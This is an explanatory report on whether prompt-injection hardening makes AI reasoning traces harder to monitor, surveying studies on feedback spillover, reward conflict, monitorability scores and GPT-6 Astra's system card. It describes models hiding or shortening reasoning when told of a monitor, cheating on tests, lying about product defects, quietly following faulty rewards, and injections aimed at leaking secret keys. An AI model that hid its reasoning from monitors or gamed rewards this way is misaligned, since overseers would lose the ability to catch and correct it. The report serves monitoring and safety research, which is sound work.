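Used together, the remedies eliminated spillover in the script task and most of it in the polynomial task, with little or no loss of reward. In the hint task, they restored mentions of the hint, but the model earned almost no reward, and each remedy used alone also reduced the reward. Using mind and face in a production agent would require training and running two models, and nobody has published a test of either remedy at that scale.

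Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought an early version of the spillover result had many caveats. Shah asked whether the effect had appeared on the first attempt or only after the researchers relaxed the experiment until it did. The second possibility would be good news for monitoring. The researchers replied that the penalties on particular words were the first they had tried, but that they had gone through a few versions of the instructions for the AI judge that applied the other penalty.

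In the early runs, the model solved 82.6% of tasks with the judge's penalty, 11 percentage points fewer than without it. In a single run four times as long, it solved 87%, and the judge's score for admissions in the trace fell to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. More training may therefore reduce the drop in tasks solved that comes with an uninformative trace, but one run can't establish that.

### Spillover in a hardened agent

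Drori and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning a behaviour that they still rewarded. Hardening penalises the behaviour itself, which is reassuring because an agent that has really learned to ignore injections has no such behaviour to leave out of its reasoning.

Spillover could still occur if the grader penalizes mentioning an injection as well as obeying it. Suppose the grader lowers the agent's score whenever the attacker's bank account number appears in its answer. An agent that quotes a suspicious payment request to warn the user would then lose as much reward as one that passes the request on as genuine. The agent would learn not to mention the request to the user, and might stop mentioning it in its reasoning trace too.

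The traces OpenAI has published don't suggest that this has happened to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen attacks, and in at least four of them GPT-5.6 calls the planted text an injection or injected instructions in its trace. For two others, the paper shows only the model's commands or answer. GPT-5.6 resisted all eight attacks, though, and a monitor matters most when the agent gives in.

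Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would follow an injection. In one of the eight examples, GPT-5.4 wrote "Need heed harness injection in description" and then followed the injection. The paper has no comparable examples of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6, and it doesn't measure how informative traces were before and after hardening.

Faulty graders could cause a different problem. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for a fair comparison of two chatbot responses, but the reward favoured whichever came from Gemini. In the third, a program had to pass some of its tests and fail others. The models learned to follow the reward in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for copies trained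 on the correct reward.

A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the runs in which the models followed the faulty reward. Some answers were three times the length limit, even though the trace discussed how to stay within it. The training did not penalise honesty. The models kept reasoning about what the prompt asked for, and the habit they had learned from the reward never appeared in the trace.

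This may be the more realistic risk for hardening, because OpenAI's attackers often exploit crude graders, such as one that counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. A defender that adapts to such a grader may never mention it. To address this problem, Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from the training runs what the reward actually favoured, then put that description in the prompt. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One coding model then wrote openly that it needed to produce a buggy solution.

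### When rewards conflict

Some rewards on the trace do no harm. Yan and Hewitt credit Kaufmann and colleagues with showing, in 2026, that traces become obfuscated when a reward on the trace conflicts with the reward on the output. Kaufmann's team, which included Shah, sorts such pairs of rewards into three classes:

- They are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do reasoning that also improves its output.
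- They are orthogonal if a trace can score well and still describe accurately how the model reached its output. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce a plan to cheat in capitals.
- They are in conflict if no accurate description of the reasoning behind a successful output can score well. Baker and colleagues' penalty belongs here, because the most rewarding strategy was to cheat and the trace couldn't say so.

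The team tested the scheme on two tasks, planting a backdoor in code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards but stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability.

Applied to hardening, the scheme gives different predictions depending on what happens to the test runs.

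| Arrangement | What the trace earns reward for | Class | Predicted effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs discarded | Nothing directly | No reward on the trace, so no conflict | None, apart from spillover |
| Test runs credited, defender still vulnerable | Not helping the attacker | In conflict | Less informative |
| Test runs credited, defender resists every attack | Nothing, since no trace helps the attacker | Orthogonal | None |
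| PIPETTE's reward for checking tool outputs | Looking for planted instructions | Probably aligned | More informative |

The second row is a conflict because the attacker wants to read the same reasoning that the agent uses to defeat an injection. The agent does best by noticing the planted text without writing down that it noticed, which is easier than hiding a long calculation.

The third row suggests that any damage would happen mostly in the middle of training, while the attacker still wins often enough for its information to matter. A trace that had become uninformative by then might stay that way, because once the defender resists everything, the reward no longer favours one kind of trace over another.

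No published experiment has tested the second row. Researchers could train two copies of a small defender against an attacker that reads its traces, changing only whether test runs count towards the reward. The most useful measurement would be how often a monitor that reads the trace catches the injections that still succeed. Overall detection rates would be misleading because the two copies would probably fail at different rates.

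### Training that makes traces more informative

Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes improves reasoning traces unintentionally. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting.

To measure monitorability, they mostly added hints to questions and asked a monitor to judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. This is fairly close to injection, since in both cases planted text may change what the model does. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other answers that it doesn't flag, so it runs from 0 to 1.

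| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures compare the best result in the first 300 steps with the starting point, so random variation alone would make them slightly positive. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Training on instruction following improved monitorability most, even when it came after other training. Science training made Qwen3-4B considerably less monitorable on tests of coding and of deliberate underperformance. Hardening also teaches a model which instructions to follow, so it might have some of the same benefit, but nobody has checked.

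Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". Measurements of the models' internal attention indicated that their answers drew less on the trace and more on the prompt as scores rose. A trace could therefore mention the hint without having much to do with the answer. Also, when an answer matches a hint, the model might have given the same answer without it. A common measure of detection tries to correct for this, but *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that it gives only an upper limit on how often a monitor catches answers that the hint caused.

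They also derived a lower limit, which can be far below the upper one. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers. The monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Fu and colleagues tried three ways of training models to describe how added information affected them. Both limits generally improved, but on one task the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.

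Developers may also be able to repair traces that training has already damaged. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for traces that make its output predictable. For each prompt q, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. A trace c with output o then earns

[ log π(o | q, c) − log(average of π(o | q, c′) over all the traces c′) ] ÷ length of o

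The reward is positive if the trace makes the output more likely than the other traces do on average, and zero if the output would have been just as likely after any of them. A model could cheat by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. The researchers discourage this by penalising changes to the outputs that follow a given trace. They also concentrate training on the least informative traces. They use no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

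They tried this on three models whose traces they had deliberately made worse:

| Model and cause of the damage | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to evade a monitor while cheating on coding tests | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating | Monitor caught 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown | Monitor caught 39.5% of lies about product defects | Monitor caught 93.1% |
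| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to write shorter traces | Lower scores for completeness and clarity | Recovered 56% of the loss on science questions |

The first two models also behaved better. Cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6% of attempts, and false denials of defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. The third model kept 80% of the savings from its shorter traces. However, monitors still missed most of the remaining cheating in the first case. Anwar and colleagues induced all the damage themselves, so it is unclear whether the method would work on damage that arises during a production run.

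OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning traces when asked to, and got worse at it with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. This is another reason for optimism, but larger models were somewhat better at it, and training can change a trace even if the model can't change it on request.

Anwar and colleagues' method doesn't reward an agent for mentioning in its trace an injection that it noticed and ignored, because the agent's output is the same as if it had never noticed. The method should help more when the injection succeeds, because the trace would then have to account for an unusual action, such as sending an email the user never asked for.

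Making the traces more informative could also make the agent look less robust in the internal attacker's test. That attacker reads the traces, so it would get better feedback, and its success rate could rise even though the agent was no easier for an outsider to hijack. A developer that judged models by that success rate might reject the version with more informative traces and keep the one whose failures are harder to see.

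## What measurements of released models show about their reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than any earlier OpenAI model, but that its reasoning traces are less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hardened Astra by scaling up the GPT-Red approach. The published measurements fit other explanations for the less informative traces better than they fit this hardening, though none of the measurements tests how well a monitor can recognise a successful injection.

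### How to score a trace

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced the tests that OpenAI uses to track its models. The suite contains 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments according to OpenAI's summary. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three kinds:

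- Intervention tests change the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, the researchers add a patient's own guess at the diagnosis to a set of case notes.
- Process tests use problems that experts know only a few ways to solve. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those methods in the trace.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the researchers can check independently. If a program passes tests that no honest program could pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

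The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it does not flag, as Xiong and colleagues' score did. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

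G-mean² doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, which makes it suitable for hardened models. F1, a more common measure, combines the share of bad runs that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a monitor correctly judges 99% of both bad and good runs, its F1 is 0.99 when half the runs are bad but only 0.66 when 1% are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Hardening makes successful injections rarer, so F1 would fall even if the traces stayed as informative as before.

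Fu and colleagues proved that detection scores on intervention tests are only an upper limit on a monitor's true detection rate. Suppose a model follows a hint on a four-option question 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. It gives the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% of the time without it. From these two rates, researchers can tell only that the hint caused at least 60 in every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets a perfect detection score, although the hint caused 94% of them.

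### Before GPT-Red

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. A monitor given only the trace did much better than one given only actions and final answers. They also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match the ability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.

During reinforcement learning, the monitorability of early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. It largely followed the number of words the models wrote. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but they are a useful baseline because both models came before GPT-5.2, the first that could have trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. In these runs, large-scale reinforcement learning without those attacks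 did little lasting harm to monitorability.

To check that their tests could detect less informative traces, Guan and colleagues trained two models of about o4-mini's size to write them. They rewarded the first model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote far less, and some of its traces were a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised the second model only for mentioning three topics, including cheating. Its score fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks, one of the 13 evaluations, but not in general.

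The second model gives reason for caution in using these tests to judge hardening. Hardening would put pressure mainly on what an agent writes about planted instructions, and none of the 13 evaluations checks whether an agent has obeyed an injection. An agent could therefore become much less open about injections while its average score barely changed.

Outside researchers can now extend the suite, because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of its datasets, the code for the score, and a filter for cases where the intervention has so little effect that the result is mostly noise (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

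### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the tests on Astra for its September 2026 system card and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The card shows the overall scores only as charts. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap was smaller for longer traces. A monitor that saw both the trace and the actions also did worse on Astra, but one that saw only the actions did better.

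Most of the gap came from shorter traces. Astra more often wrote an empty or nearly empty trace, which gives a monitor nothing to read. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests, but not on the destructive actions test or the test with the patient's guess. In the latter, the guess influenced Astra's diagnoses, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of it. In short traces on the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was getting around a restriction.

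OpenAI and Britain's AISI also measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. The system card includes both sets of results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its trace (OpenAI, traces of 750–1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its trace (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without a trace (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
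| Deliberate wrong answers that a trace monitor catches when the model is told to hide them (OpenAI) | – | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

In one control test, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol reasoned about the question anyway. Astra filled its reasoning trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. AISI cautions that some of the maths problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure.

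Telling Astra about a monitor was sometimes enough to make it write less reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server and analyzed only the successful attacks. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read the reasoning traces caught all of these attacks. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much shorter traces and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no trace. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

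These results matter for prompt injection because an attacker can plant instructions about the agent's reasoning as well as its task. An injection might tell the agent to send a file and write about something else in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 would probably have failed to control its reasoning this way, but Astra might manage it. OpenAI's tests put such instructions in messages the model had reason to trust, so they don't show how often Astra would accept them from a web page. Hardening should make a model less likely to accept them from there.

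Astra's ability to hide its reasoning has limits. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it couldn't solve without writing out the steps, and asked it to solve them secretly during a coding job. A monitor that saw everything always noticed. But an agent needs little reasoning to forward an email, so this limit offers less protection against injections than against elaborate sabotage.

The trend has continued since September. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In December, AISI reported that leading models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

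### What could have caused it

Better pretraining is the best-supported explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure how well it predicts using perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word or fragment, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. In a November 2026 OpenAI study, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace.

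Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning out. But they conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects evidence for the same link with perplexity and urges all leading developers to publish their own figures.

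Architecture may have contributed too. According to a press report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through some layers more than once and so does more computation before producing each word. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but that statement doesn't cover how much Astra can do without a trace.

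Shorter reasoning accounts for most of the measured decline, but that doesn't explain why the reasoning got shorter. A better pretrained model needs to write out fewer steps, and developers have commercial reasons to want shorter traces, which are cheaper and faster to generate. Both would make a model harder to monitor even if nobody had attacked it in training.

Developers may also have rewarded or penalised traces by mistake. Anthropic has disclosed an error that exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for some Claude models. OpenAI also graded traces by accident, and Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra was under no significant pressure of this kind. Even so, accidental grading makes it risky to attribute differences between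 one company's hardened models and another's less hardened models to hardening.

Three observations count against hardening as the main cause. First, the decline appeared in tests of medical diagnosis and coding that contain no injections, whereas the model that Guan and colleagues penalised for particular topics changed on only one test. Second, GPT-5.5 had almost no control over its traces, although OpenAI had already trained it and other models on automated attacks. Third, the result of the test with the patient's guess doesn't look like feedback spillover, because Astra acknowledged the guess more often than Sol in its final answers but less often in its traces.

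These measurements don't completely rule out an effect from hardening. Control over reasoning traces fell with more post-training in the models that OpenAI studied in March 2026, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. That reinforcement learning includes hardening, which OpenAI expanded for Astra. But so much else changed between the two models that a small contribution from hardening would be impossible to isolate.

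### A measurement that would isolate hardening

OpenAI could isolate the effect by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one on tasks that include GPT-Red's attacks and the other on the same tasks without them. Researchers would then compare the two on the standard monitorability tests at equal trace lengths, and on a new test of how often a monitor recognises a successful injection. If OpenAI did the hardening as a separate stage, researchers could instead measure one model just before and just after it, which would take less training. That wouldn't work for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI mixed the attacks with ordinary tasks when training it.

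Anwar and colleagues have already used the before-and-after design to test their method for making traces more informative. On models with undamaged traces, the extra training made it easier for monitors to predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. Researchers could use the same comparison to test hardening.

The new test would need many runs because a monitor can be tested only on injections that work. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. At those rates, collecting 100 successes would take about 2,700 runs with Sol and 48,000 with Astra. OpenAI ran a comparable number for Astra's system card, simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks. Researchers could also reduce the number of runs by using attacks tuned on Astra itself, which would succeed more often.

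The results would show whether a loss of monitorability cancels the benefit of hardening. What matters to users is the share of injections that succeed without anyone noticing:

undetected hijackings = attack success rate × share of successes that the monitor misses

If a monitor caught 90% of the successful injections against Sol and none of those against Astra, the rate of undetected successful injections would still fall from 0.38% to 0.21%. It would rise only if the monitor caught more than 94% of Sol's failures and almost none of Astra's. Outside attackers' success rates fell less between the two models than GPT-Red's did, so a weaker monitor could offset more of the improvement against them.

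No developer seems to have published measurements of a model's monitorability before and after hardening alone. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended that developers consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. Hardening is one of those decisions, and OpenAI already has the attacks and monitorability tests it would need to measure the effect.

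### What GPT-5.6's printed traces show

The closest thing to direct evidence is eight attacks that Wallace and colleagues print in the GPT-Red paper. GPT-5.6 openly called at least four of them injections. One, in a company document, tried to make the agent send a secret key to a Slack channel. GPT-5.6 wrote, "We have malicious prompt injection in file. Ignore." In another, fake market data included an instruction to recommend turning off a security setting. The model wrote that it must ignore the injection because tool output is untrusted, then looked up the figures the user wanted.

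These traces are terse, but that seems to be how these models write in general and probably isn't a result of hardening. The printed reasoning from before the attacks, about ordinary steps such as finding a document, is just as terse, and so is the trace in which GPT-5.4 gave in to the fake market data.

The examples show that GPT-5.6 still sometimes names injections after hardening. That rules out the worst outcome, in which the model learns to resist attacks and never mentions them. But the examples can't establish how often it names them. Wallace and colleagues call the examples random, but even if they are, four out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. They also print only one representative turn from each run.

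The examples also don't allow a comparison with older models. For at least four attacks, the paper shows only the tool call or command with which the older model obeyed, not its reasoning. Most importantly, GPT-5.6 resisted all eight attacks, and an agent that recognises an injection has no reason to hide it unless the attacker is reading its reasoning. An agent that falls for an injection may never have recognised it as one, in which case its trace can at best show where it got the idea for its action.

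A model that mentions the injections it resists still helps a monitor. The developer learns that someone is attacking its users and can block the page or warn others who visited it. The developer can also distinguish an agent that noticed the attack and refused from one that ignored the text by luck and might obey a slightly different version. If the agent writes that a file contains an injection but follows the file's instructions anyway, the monitor can easily catch the contradiction.

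A short remark such as "Malicious prompt injection in file" can alert a monitor, but it doesn't identify which instruction the agent rejected or what that instruction would have done, so the monitor needs to see the file as well. The absence of a remark can also be informative, but only if the monitor knows how often the agent mentions the injections it notices. If GPT-5.6 mentioned 95% of them, an unexpected bank transfer with no such remark would suggest that the agent had been fooled, but the missing remark would be much weaker evidence if it mentioned only half.
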